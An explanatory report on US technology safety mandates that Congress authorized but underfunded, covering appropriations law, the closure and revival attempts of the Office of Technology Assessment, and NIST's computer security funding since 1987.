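# Technology safety mandates that legislatures authorized but did not fund

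## How a law can create a duty without paying for it

Legislatures often set up an office to oversee a technology, or order an existing agency to write safety rules for one, but provide little or no money for the work. This happens easily in the United States because Congress creates an office in one law and funds it in another, and nothing forces it to pass the second. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, closed in 1995 when Congress stopped funding it, but the law that created it is still in force. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has existed in law since 1990 but did not open until 1998. European Union law can oblige a member state to have a regulator, but the state's own parliament sets the regulator's budget.

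An unfunded mandate, in the plain sense of the words, is an office or duty that a law creates without providing the money to carry it out. American budget lawyers usually use the phrase instead for costs that federal law imposes on states or businesses.

### Two laws and two sets of committees

Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". The Constitution does not require a separate authorization. The House added that step to its rules in 1837 and the Senate in 1850, according to *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Saturno 2023). Arguments over new policy had been delaying the bills that funded the government, and members wanted to keep policy and funding separate.

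An authorization is a law that creates an agency, a program or a duty, sets its powers, and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. It releases no money. An appropriation is a separate law, usually passed each year, that lets an agency hire people, sign contracts and make payments.

Congress authorizes programs and funds them through different committees. A bill creating a technology safety office goes to the committees that handle the subject, often the House science committee or the Senate commerce committee, but only the appropriations committees write appropriation bills. *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of the spending law manual published by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an authorization act as "basically a directive to Congress itself", which Congress may follow or alter when it appropriates money.

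When a law authorizes a specific sum, that sum can limit later appropriations but doesn't guarantee them. Explicit sums became common in the 1920s, along with the phrase "authorized to be appropriated", and in 1937 alone Congress passed more than a hundred laws containing them. Because the rules of both chambers restrict appropriations that no law has authorized, members came to treat the authorized sum as a ceiling, and any member can object to a larger amount. But the House can waive the rule, and an appropriation above the authorized sum is valid once it becomes law. Congress can also provide half the sum or none of it. Under House precedents, even the words "not less than" in front of a figure create no obligation to provide it. In 1970 Congress authorized airport grants of "not less than" certain amounts and then appropriated less. A grant recipient sued, and in *City of Los Angeles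 v. Adams* (1977) the federal appeals court in Washington held that the smaller sum governed, though the agency still had to distribute it by the formula in the original act.

An amount in an authorizing law binds an agency only when the law reserves it for a specific purpose and the agency then receives a lump-sum appropriation that doesn't mention that purpose. In that case, GAO requires the agency to honor the reservation. For this reason, the immigration service had to set aside $2 million of its general funds in 1978 for cases against alleged Nazi war criminals. A sponsor who expects appropriators to overlook a new office could use the same wording, but it works only if the parent agency has a lump sum to draw on, and the money comes out of the agency's other work.

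### An invented office through three budgets

Suppose Congress creates an Office of Robot Safety inside a government department. The act authorizes $20 million for each of three fiscal years, which begin on 1 October, and orders the office to publish a testing standard by the end of the second year. Planners want 60 staff, at $200,000 each including overhead, and a laboratory that costs $8 million a year to run. Congress then appropriates nothing for the first year, $5 million for the second, and $12 million for the third.

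| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Funding gap | What a full year of the money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $0 | $20 million | Nothing |
| 2 | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million | 25 staff |
| 3 | $20 million | $12 million | $8 million | 60 staff and no laboratory |

In the first year, the head of the department may try to borrow people. An agency can generally move money within one appropriation, which budget officials call reprogramming, so if the department has a broad salaries account that covers this kind of work, three engineers might start on the standard. Moving money from one appropriation to another is a transfer, which must be authorized by law. In 1992 the United States Information Agency, short of money in its salaries account, paid for a $4.6 million exhibition out of funds for building radio facilities and wrongly called the move a reprogramming.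 GAO found that the radio money was not available for exhibitions.

The second year will probably begin without a regular appropriation. Congress is usually late, and in the meantime it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level. The stopgap that ran from 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 held most programs to their 2025 rates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*. For the robot office, the previous year's level is zero. If its $5 million arrives at the end of January, the office has eight months to spend it, because yearly money lapses on 30 September unless the appropriation act provides otherwise. Even if all 25 people started the day the money arrived, their pay would use only $3.3 million by 30 September. Some of the money will probably go unspent, and an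 opponent can cite that the next year as proof that the office needs no more.

By the third year, the standard is overdue and the office still lacks the laboratory needed to develop it. The office has received $17 million of a possible $60 million, or 28%. Supporters can correctly say that its budget rose by 140% in a year, and critics can correctly say that it has published nothing. The missing $43 million does not carry over, so an appropriator who wanted to make up the loss in year three would be limited by that year's ceiling of $20 million.

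When a program's authorization expires, the office running it need not close, because Congress can keep funding the program and does so on a large scale. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began and 308 more that would expire during the year. It matched 512 of the expired authorizations to 2026 appropriations totaling $494 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* counted 1,264 expired authorizations. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a 500 Billion Oversight Failure*, 491 of them received $516 billion in appropriations for that year.

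The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, regards programs funded after their authorization lapsed as a failure of oversight. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, in *Proposals to Address Unauthorized Appropriations Would Likely Do More Harm Than Good*, attributed the lapses partly to political polarization and partly to members treating renewal as a low priority. It opposed making renewal a condition of funding because that would add hurdles to a process that already runs late. The figures suggest that a current authorization has little effect on which programs get funded. They are of little help in identifying offices that have a valid law but no money, because the Budget Office has to report on programs with money and a lapsed authorization but has no duty to list these offices.

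### Four kinds of gap

Some offices created by law never open, or open years late. The Chemical Safety Board did not open until eight years after it was created. An unopened office has no director to testify about what it lacks and no staff to draft a budget request, so people outside it have to make the case for funding.

Congress can also stop funding an office after years of operation, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment, without repealing the law that created it. The staff leave and take their knowledge with them, but the law remains, and a later Congress could revive the office with an appropriation alone.

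An unfunded duty is harder to see when Congress gives it to an existing agency, because no line in the budget drops to zero. Saturno points out that authorizing laws do not have to follow the account structure of appropriation bills, so it can be difficult to compare what Congress authorized with what it appropriated. The agency either takes people off older work to do the new work or does the new work slowly.

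Lastly, a legislature can appropriate far less than it authorized, as it did for the robot office in years two and three. The gap between the two sums can overstate the shortfall, because a sponsor may write a generous number into the bill and the office may be able to do most of its job on half of it. Where an independent estimate of the duty's cost exists, it is better to compare the appropriation with that.

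A program can also receive money before a law specifically authorizes it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing unit, was funded this way. This is lawful because a parent agency's general powers are usually enough authorization, and under GAO's doctrine an appropriation for something new "carries its own authorization".

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 covers bills that would make states, local governments, tribes or private businesses spend their own money. The Congressional Budget Office must flag such bills when the cost passes a threshold, originally $50 million a year for governments and $100 million for the private sector, adjusted yearly for inflation. A member can then object on the floor to a bill that imposes costs above the threshold on other governments without paying for them. These procedures do not apply to duties that a bill places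 on a federal agency.

### What an agency may do with a duty and no money

The Antideficiency Act bars the director of an unfunded office from starting work and billing Congress later. According to GAO's *Antideficiency Act* summary, officials may not spend more than an appropriation contains or commit the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money. *Antideficiency Act Background*, an older GAO explanation, says the balance of the appropriation must cover the whole cost of any commitment. An official who breaks the rules can be suspended without pay, dismissed, fined or imprisoned, and the head of the agency must report the violation to the president and Congress.

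An agency that lacks funding for a safety mandate cannot rely on volunteers instead. The Antideficiency Act bars agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. Since 1990, that exception has excluded regular, continuing government work, such as writing a testing standard, if suspending it would not imminently threaten life or property.

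When Congress merely provides too little money for a legal duty, the duty still stands. In the leading case, *United States v. Langston* (1886), a statute entitled the American representative in Haiti to $7,500 a year, but Congress appropriated only $5,000. The Supreme Court let the representative, John Langston, recover the difference because the smaller appropriation contained no words changing the law. But if an appropriation act expressly bars funds for an activity, the agency must stop that activity, even if another statute requires it.

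Langston's victory does little for people who would benefit from a safety office. He could sue for a fixed salary, but someone who wants a robot standard has no such claim on the Treasury. In many statutes Congress limits even money claims by making payment "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the government owes only what Congress has provided for the purpose. A federal appeals court applied the phrase that way in 1999, ruling against a tribal public safety department that had expected full funding based on past years. When the same phrase qualifies a duty to act, the agency can argue that the duty itself does not apply until Congress provides the money.

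### How courts treat delay

People who want the work done can still sue for delay. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to decide matters "within a reasonable time" and lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". American courts mostly judge the second of these by a test from a telephone case. The Federal Communications Commission had sat for almost five years on the question of whether AT&T owed its customers refunds, and a consumer group asked the appeals court in Washington to force a decision. Judge Harry Edwards (1984), in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, gathered six considerations from earlier cases, which lawyers call the TRAC factors:

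1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
2. A timetable in the statute can give that rule its content.
3. Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider what speeding up one task would do to the agency's other and more pressing work.
5. The court should weigh the interests that the delay harms.
6. The court need not find any bad faith behind the delay.

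By then the commission had promised dates for its decisions, so the court did not rule on whether the delay justified an order. It kept the case open until the commission finished.

*In re Barr Laboratories* (1991) made the fourth factor the most important one for an agency short of money. Barr, a maker of generic drugs, asked the same court to order the Food and Drug Administration to rule on 23 of its applications. The statutory limit was 180 days, and Barr put the average wait at 336 days. Citeline's *Barr's Attempt to Force Faster ANDA Reviews Denied by Appellate Court* quotes Judge Stephen Williams's opinion at length. The court agreed that the agency was breaking the law and rejected its argument that the deadline was only a recommendation. But it refused to issue the order because moving Barr to the head of the queue would push every other firm back a place, with "no net gain". More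 resources or better use of the existing ones might help, but the court could supply neither.

Twelve years later the court went further in a case with no statutory deadline. The Mashpee Wampanoag of Cape Cod had waited more than five years for federal officials to begin considering their petition for tribal recognition. The responsible bureau had averaged fewer than 11 people working on such petitions, and GAO thought the backlog might take 15 years to clear. A trial judge ordered a decision within a year. In *Mashpee Wampanoag Tribal Council, Inc. v. Norton* (Ginsburg, 2003), the court sent the case back because the trial judge had not weighed the bureau's limited resources or the effect on other petitioners.

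A group suing over an overdue safety rule has a somewhat stronger case than Barr did, because the third factor favors it and there may be no competitors waiting in line for the same decision. The agency can still argue that it would have to take staff off other safety rules.

Other courts have been stricter where Congress set a deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* (2016) lists several Endangered Species Act rulings in which a lack of money did not excuse officials from their duty to designate protected habitat. One of them, *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), concerned a small fish, the silvery minnow. The appeals court in Denver held that an agency that misses a statutory deadline has "unlawfully withheld" action, which a court must compel. It therefore did not apply the balancing test that had favored the drug regulators. The Washington court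 does not always excuse agencies either. In *In re Aiken County* (2013), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stopped reviewing the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It still had about $11 million for the review, though this was far too little to finish it. The court ordered the commission to continue until the money ran out or Congress changed the law.

So a lawsuit can sometimes make an agency spend what it has, or move a task up the list. It cannot make Congress appropriate.

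### Why legislatures do it

The most procedural explanation is that different committees authorize programs and fund them, so the members who write an authorization do not have to find the money, and those who do may have had no part in writing the law. Saturno, drawing on the budget scholars Allen Schick and Louis Fisher, describes how authorizing committees turned to short-term authorizations after the Second World War partly to influence the appropriators. At the end of the war, an estimated 95% of programs had long-term or indefinite authorizations; twenty years later, about a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal. On this account, a figure like the robot office's $20 million is an opening bid from one committee to another, and a shortfall is normal.

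Appropriators tend to cite spending caps as the reason mandates go unfunded. Congress has put legal limits on yearly appropriations for long stretches since 1990, and the Budget Control Act of 2011 set them for every year from 2012 to 2021, with automatic cuts if Congress went over. Only appropriations count against a cap, so funding a new office under one means taking money from something that already has staff and defenders. Caps are a good explanation for a lean decade but a poor one for the broader habit of authorizing without funding. Langston was short of his salary in the 1880s, and the overall caps lapsed in 2002 and did not return until the 2011 act.

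A more cynical explanation is that legislators can win votes by passing a safety law even if they never fund it. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members seek re-election partly by claiming credit and taking positions, and that a position can win votes whether or not anything comes of it. Voters can easily see a law passed after a disaster, but the appropriation comes later, as one line among thousands. The theory fits unfunded safety offices well, but the record would look the same if a sincere sponsor had fought for the money and lost. The sponsors' actions in the following budget rounds are better evidence of their motives than the lack of funding.

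Sometimes the shortfall is deliberate. Saturno notes that Congress may withhold money to stop an agency from issuing or enforcing rules that a statute requires. Opponents who lost the vote on the law get another chance every year, in a smaller committee and with less publicity, and they do not need the votes for repeal.

A president who dislikes an office can also request no money for it in the yearly budget or leave its top posts empty. The president has less freedom to withhold money that Congress has already appropriated. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress, and must release them if Congress has not agreed within 45 days of session. The act does not allow delays for policy reasons. GAO monitors compliance and can sue. In 2006 it found 13 cases in which agencies were withholding money that the president had proposed to cancel,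 and the agencies released all of it after GAO asked. The dispute is now larger. *Gil on the Hill February 2026*, a science policy newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, raised the question of whether the administration would spend the year's appropriations, most of which Congress had passed.

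## The Office of Technology Assessment, closed in 1995 but still in law

Congress passed the law creating the Office of Technology Assessment in October 1972 and funded the office from fiscal year 1974 until early 1996. It has appropriated nothing for the office since then, a period now longer than the years it was funded.

### What the 1972 act set up

In the 1960s members of Congress voted on the moon program, missile defenses and a supersonic airliner, and much of the expert testimony they heard came from the executive agencies that wanted the money. Members of both parties complained about this. Representative Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, began as an environmental idea. But Kunkle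 (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concluded that the wish for advice independent of the president did more to get the office created.

Some opponents of the proposal called it "technology arrestment" and expected regulation in disguise. Larry Ruff, an economist, told a House subcommittee in 1970 that nobody could predict a technology's effects and that charging polluters a fee would do more good. Some members of Congress feared that the new office would take over their committees' work. The sponsors replied that it would supply information, not regulate or make policy. In Kunkle's view, these early answers limited what the office could become. Congress kept tight control, and the office mostly answered requests instead of issuing warnings on its own.

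The act required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The act's other terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes in detail, were mostly about who controlled the office. A Technology Assessment Board set policy and appointed the director, who was a nonvoting member. Its voting members were six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties regardless of which held the majority. The chair alternated between the two chambers.

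A committee chair could request a study, alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress could not request one on their own. The office could not run laboratories, but it could hire contractors, obtain information from executive agencies and accept unpaid help, which the Antideficiency Act bars most agencies from doing.

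Section 12 of the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 authorized up to $5 million in total for fiscal years 1973 and 1974, and "such sums as may be necessary" after that. The authorization therefore has no end date, and no later Congress has had to renew it. The first appropriation was $2 million for fiscal 1974, 40% of the two-year ceiling.

### How the office made an assessment

Once the office had accepted a request, its staff turned the committee's broad concern into a question they could study. Contractors and a panel of outside advisers helped define the scope early on. Staff and contractors then collected information and consulted experts and interest groups. Their draft report set out several policies Congress might adopt, with the arguments for and against each, but did not recommend one. After outside reviewers checked the draft, the finished report went to the committee that had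 asked for it and usually to the public, though the board could withhold it. A full assessment generally took between 18 months and two years.

OTA deliberately made no recommendation. The National Academies, the private scientific bodies that Congress also consults, usually try to bring their experts to a consensus on what Congress should do. Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that many members instead want a trustworthy account of their options so that they can decide for themselves.

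The office produced about 750 publications, counting background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

Congress appropriated $21.3 million for the office in fiscal 1995, its last full year, before a midyear cut of $650,000. In the closure debate, members put the figure slightly too high, at $22 million. Adjusted for inflation, the budget peaked in 1992 at about 5% above its 1995 level.

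Published staff figures range from about 140 to 210, mainly because they cover different groups of people. From fiscal 1978 Congress capped the number of "staff employees", first at 130 and from 1985 at 143. The president's budget documents show 42 people in 1974, 151 in 1977 and exactly 143 in every year from 1985 to 1991. They then show 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993, although the cap had not changed. The Congressional Research Service thinks the office may have started including contractors in its total. If so, it had about 140 employees in the early 1990s and another 50 to 70 people on contract.

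### How Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections on a promise to shrink the federal government, and their leaders wanted to start with Congress itself. The House did not formally appoint its members to the office's board in the new Congress, so the senators served as the board alone. In June 1995 Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, proposed ending the office's funding. He told the House that the office had done a good job but other agencies could do the same work.

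Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed a cheaper alternative that would have moved most of the money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff at the Library of Congress. It would have eliminated 50 of 190 jobs and cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate appropriators objected that a merger would "substantially harm" the research service, and the final law did not include one.

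House and Senate negotiators agreed on 27 July 1995 to close OTA. "OTA is history," Sternberg wrote in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. President Clinton vetoed the bill in October for a reason unrelated to OTA. He objected to Congress passing its own budget before finishing the budget for the rest of the government. Congress sent him an identical bill, which he signed on 19 November.

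The act that closed the office provided $3.6 million for an "orderly closure", referred to the office's "abolition" and covered the disposal of its photocopiers. It left in place the 1972 act that had created the office.

Cost alone does not explain the closure well. The office received about $21 million of a federal budget of roughly $1.5 trillion, and Congress also rejected a version that would have cost a third less. The closure let the new majority show that it would cut Congress's own budget first, and the office was an easy target because complaints about it went back more than 15 years.

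### The charges against the office

Even the office's supporters tended to concede that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. Defenders pointed out that the staff also briefed members, testified and wrote short memoranda while the long studies were under way. Rush Holt, a Democratic representative and physicist, said in 2006 that many of the old reports were still useful. That is a good defense of them as reference works, but it doesn't help a committee that needed an answer before a vote. National Academies studies, the proposed substitute, also took about 18 months on average, often after six to nine months of contract negotiation.

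The charge of excessive cost was weaker. In 1979 a Senate appropriations hearing considered allegations that many of the office's contracts had run over budget or over time. The office replied that most overruns came from changes to the scope of the work, which were likely when contractors joined before the question was settled. A better test would be what similar work costs elsewhere. In its budget request for fiscal 2005, GAO asked for $545,000 for four new staff and contract support, enough for one assessment a year. Such studies therefore seem to be expensive for any agency that does them properly.

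The most damaging accusation against the office was bias. In *Fat City* (1980), the reporter Donald Lambro wrote that many of its studies matched the interests and views of Senator Edward Kennedy. In 1984 the office published a skeptical background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Experts from the missile defense program and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the paper's accuracy. The office's director sent it to three reviewers, who praised it and told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described those reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defense and accused some of the office's staff of putting discrediting the program ahead of balanced analysis.

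Holt answered that the technology would not work as its backers claimed, "so they said so". Heritage itself, in the same 1984 paper, called the office's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. The board's equal party split gave Republicans a check on full assessments, but Heritage worried most about products the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Peha thought that long one-party dominance of Congress would have made any such office look partisan to the minority. Richard Sclove went further in a 2010 report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, arguing that no assessment can be fully objective because choosing what to study and what to count as a harm involves values.

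Packard argued mostly that the office duplicated other agencies' work, a complaint that did not originate with Republicans. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, told the office that colleagues kept asking him whether it repeated other agencies' studies. Defenders replied that no other body did the same job. Senator Daniel Inouye said in 1995 that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' requests. Events after 1995 mostly support Inouye's view.

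The rules on who could request a study may have hurt the office as much as any of these complaints. They kept it from getting too many requests, but they also meant that most members had never used it, so few of them stood to lose anything when Packard's bill came up.

### What Congress used instead

The House appropriators had expected the Congressional Research Service, GAO, the National Academies and the universities to fill any gap. The research service was never instructed to do technology assessments. In 1999 it spread most of its science analysts among its other divisions. Its managers thought this improved the analysts' work, but Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the Office of Technology Assessment, thought it diluted the service's coverage of science policy. Congress's requests and mandates for National Academies reports rose from the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress to 59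 in 1997–98, but returned to the old level by 2001–02.

GAO published its first technology assessment, on the use of biometrics at the border, in November 2002. Congress had told it to spend up to $500,000 of its existing appropriation on a trial. For the next few years Congress wanted more assessments but mostly did not want to pay for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006). The Senate committee proposed $1 million for three studies in fiscal 2003, but the final law left the money out. GAO studied cybersecurity anyway. The next year the House committee told GAO to fund three studies "within existing resources". When GAO asked for $545,000, the Senate committee supported the work but did not intend to fund it separately. Congress first agreed on specific money, $2.5 million, for fiscal 2008.

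GAO had published three assessments by the end of 2009. It published thirteen more by the end of 2019, on subjects such as climate engineering, new reactor designs and artificial intelligence. Sixteen in 18 years is a small number for a body that was supposed to make the older office unnecessary, though it is not directly comparable with that office's 750 products, many of which were short.

In 2018 Congress encouraged GAO to give this work a more prominent office. In January 2019 GAO announced its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which started with 49 people. GAO planned to have 70 by the end of that fiscal year and eventually between 100 and 140, depending on demand.

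That growth is difficult to follow through the budget because the team has no appropriation of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) lists the bodies that Congress's yearly funding bill pays for, and GAO appears there as a single agency. The team also has no law of its own, so GAO can expand or shrink it without a new one.

Congress also commissioned a study of whether it needed a separate science advice body. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent organization that reviews how government works, published its answer in October 2019. It found that new technology was increasing Congress's need for expertise while "nearly every" indicator of its capacity was falling. It recommended three changes:

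- GAO should expand its technology assessment work and adapt its procedures to it.
- The Congressional Research Service should offer more quick advice on science.
- Congress should create a science and technology adviser's office, which would help committees recruit experts and look ahead for coming issues, and a council to coordinate the various bodies.

The study did not evaluate reopening the Office of Technology Assessment. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, told a House committee that the panel did not consider reopening a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen not to do it for 25 years and he doubted support for it would last. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, replied that GAO's culture might not suit work involving values and long-range forecasting, and that the study did not explain how the proposed adviser would choose topics.

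### Whether Congress legislated worse without it

Supporters of the agency often say that its closure led to worse laws. *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a summary from the office of Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, of his bill to revive the agency, argues that Americans are living with the "repercussions" of the closure, and cites data privacy and artificial intelligence.

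The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and that the number of hearings fell by 63% between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses. Congress lost some of its ability to study difficult subjects. But both comparisons start more than a decade before the office closed, so its closure can't account for the whole decline.

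The brief rise in requests to the National Academies also has several possible explanations. Members of Congress may have missed the office and then found the Academies a poor replacement, they may have wanted fewer long studies than the office's admirers supposed, or tight budgets may have limited their requests. The Congressional Research Service does not choose among these.

The office's influence was hard to measure even when it was open. Its admirers credit it with helping to shape laws on energy, health and national security, and one of its late reports, in 1994, dealt with information security. But the influence of a report that sets out several options and recommends none is hard to trace in a statute, and Sasser had heard that most of the reports ended up in a warehouse. There is also no agreed measure of the quality of technology laws for comparing the years before and after 1995.

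A 2019 study from Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and instead attributed the problem to the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. If that is right, a reopened office would help only if committees also had staff with the time and training to use its reports.

When the office closed in 1995, Congress lost its only in-house source of in-depth technology studies, and GAO did not publish one until 2002. Whether any particular law would have been better with the office open is a matter of judgment.

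### Attempts to reopen it

If Congress revived the office through an appropriation alone, it would still have to appoint a board, the board would have to choose a director, and the office would need staff and a building. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might also want to state its intention to revive the office, since the 1995 act spoke of "abolition". There is a precedent in the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures. It also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

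Members have tried to do the same for the technology office many times. The main attempts to provide or authorize money were these:

| Year | Attempt | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill by Rush Holt | $20 million a year | No action |
| 2002 | Holt amendment | $4 million | Rules Committee did not allow a vote |
| 2003 | Bill by Holt | $20 million a year | No action |
| 2003 | Holt amendment | $7 million | Rules Committee did not allow a vote |
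| 2007 | Bill by Senator Chuck Hagel | $25 million a year | No action |
| 2011 and 2014 | Holt amendments | $2.5 million | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Takano amendment | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179–223 |
| 2019 | House version of the funding bill for Congress | $6 million | Final law left it out |
| 2025 | Request from 34 House Democrats | $6 million | No money in the 2026 law |

The three bills would have given the office a new authorization, which it did not strictly need. The amendments would have provided money, but the later ones would have provided very little. At $200,000 a person, $2.5 million would have paid for about a dozen people. The amendments' sponsors also had to take the money from elsewhere in Congress's own budget, usually proposing to use building funds.

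The 2019 attempt to fund the office again came closest to succeeding. House appropriators included $6 million in their bill that May and wrote that the office would complement GAO's work, but the final act in December contained nothing for it. By then GAO had its new science team, and the National Academy of Public Administration had advised Congress to build on that team, which gave any negotiator looking for savings an argument against funding the office.

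That September Takano and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, introduced bills to redesign the office. The bills would have let any member request a study and allowed staff to give quick briefings without board review, which would have addressed the complaints about slowness and narrow access. Neither bill had advanced by the following spring. Takano reintroduced his in the next few years, and late in 2025 his office told the Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) that it looked forward to reintroducing legislation later in that Congress.

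In June 2025 a House appropriations subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget by almost half, from $811.9 million to $415 million, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*. Democrats said the White House was angry about GAO's investigations into whether the administration could withhold money that Congress had approved. The full committee passed the bill 34 to 28. Senate appropriators refused the cut, and the law Congress passed in November 2025 kept GAO at $811.9 million.

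House Republicans tried again to cut GAO's budget in May 2026, proposing $611.9 million, or 25% less, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). Senate appropriators responded with a draft of $860 million, and Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, noted that the agency still had no permanent head after its leader retired in 2025. On 8 December 2026 negotiators released a joint text with $861 million for GAO, according to Nehls (2026), in *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR*, but Congress had yet to pass it.

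The dispute was about GAO's role as a budget watchdog, not its technology work. But the science team shares GAO's appropriation, so a cut of a quarter or a half would probably have reduced the team's funding too.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has drafted a bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), that would write GAO's team into law for ten years and require GAO to list the team's budget separately. The commission's fact sheet says the bill would "appropriate" $13.4 million a year, but the bill only authorizes that sum and requires the team to do its work "to the extent possible through appropriated funding". If $13.4 million were the whole budget, it would pay for about 67 people at $200,000 each, fewer than half of the 140 that GAO once had in mind. The commission also drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), which would create the congressional science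 adviser's office that the 2019 study recommended. When the commission published both drafts in July 2026, it was still looking for members to sponsor the Tech FUTURES Act.

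## Computer security at the US standards agency since 1987

Congress can also underfund a safety duty by giving it to an agency that already has other work. The Computer Security Act of 1987, which President Reagan signed in January 1988, made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting unclassified information in government computers. The bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later that year. NIST also helps with voting machine standards and houses the government's AI testing center, but it has worked on computer security for much longer, alongside a far better-funded agency.

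### Why Congress chose the civilian agency

Under the Brooks Act of 1965, the Commerce Department set computer standards for federal agencies. In 1977 the department's National Bureau of Standards issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published method of scrambling data that banks came to depend on. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, had advised on the design of DES.

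In September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that gave the NSA's director a leading role in securing federal computers, including those holding "sensitive" but unclassified information. An NSA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive. The privacy group EPIC reproduces the memo in its online archive *Computer Security Act of 1987*. In 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, defined "sensitive" to include information on the government's economic, financial and agricultural interests. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data worth spending money on.

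Companies that sold access to online databases feared that the NSA would restrict public information. Bankers objected because the NSA had announced that it would stop endorsing new DES products, and they did not want to replace their existing ones. Poindexter's successor withdrew the definition in March 1987, but the committees still wanted a law. The main reason, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), was that the 1984 directive could give the national security agencies too large a role in setting civilian standards.

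Congress knew it was choosing the agency with less expertise. The NSA's director, William Odom, testified that the bill would duplicate work his agency already did. Kammer supported the bill but said the NSA had technical skills the bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. A manufacturer of encryption devices said the NSA was more methodical and called the bureau's approach "laissez faire".

Congress tried to use the NSA's knowledge without giving the agency control. The bureau would write the standards and adopt NSA guidelines only where it judged that they suited civilian needs. The secretary of commerce would issue the standards, and they could be overruled only by the president, who had to notify Congress promptly. Each federal agency had to identify its sensitive systems within six months, write a security plan for each within a year, and train its staff.

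### What NIST had to work with

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that, even with help from the NSA's computer security center, the act would cost the bureau $4 million to $5 million a year, about half of it for research. The committee noted that the bill only authorized the work. According to the CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, a revised draft would have protected the bureau's other work by providing a separate appropriation for computer security. The bill the committee reported had no such provision.

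OTA's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a 1994 report, gave the sums that NIST received:

| Fiscal year | Appropriated for computer security | Paid by other agencies | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $1.1 million | $0.4 million | 16 |
| 1988 | $1.0 million | $0.7 million | 17 |
| 1989 | $2.7 million | $0.8 million | 33 |
| 1991 | $3.3 million | $1.6 million | 37 |
| 1993 | $3.9 million | $2.1 million | 35 |
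| 1995 | $4.5 million | $2.0 million | 38 (estimate) |

Congress gave the bureau slightly less in the act's first year than in the year before. By 1995 the appropriation had roughly quadrupled, an increase of $3.4 million. The total was then within the range of the original estimate, but that estimate covered only new work, on top of the $1.1 million the bureau was already getting. The increase was still below the low end of the estimate, even before allowing for eight years of inflation.

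Other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, supplied between 30% and 40% of the standards agency's computer security funding in the early 1990s. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was therefore paying for much of the work that Congress had wanted to keep under civilian control.

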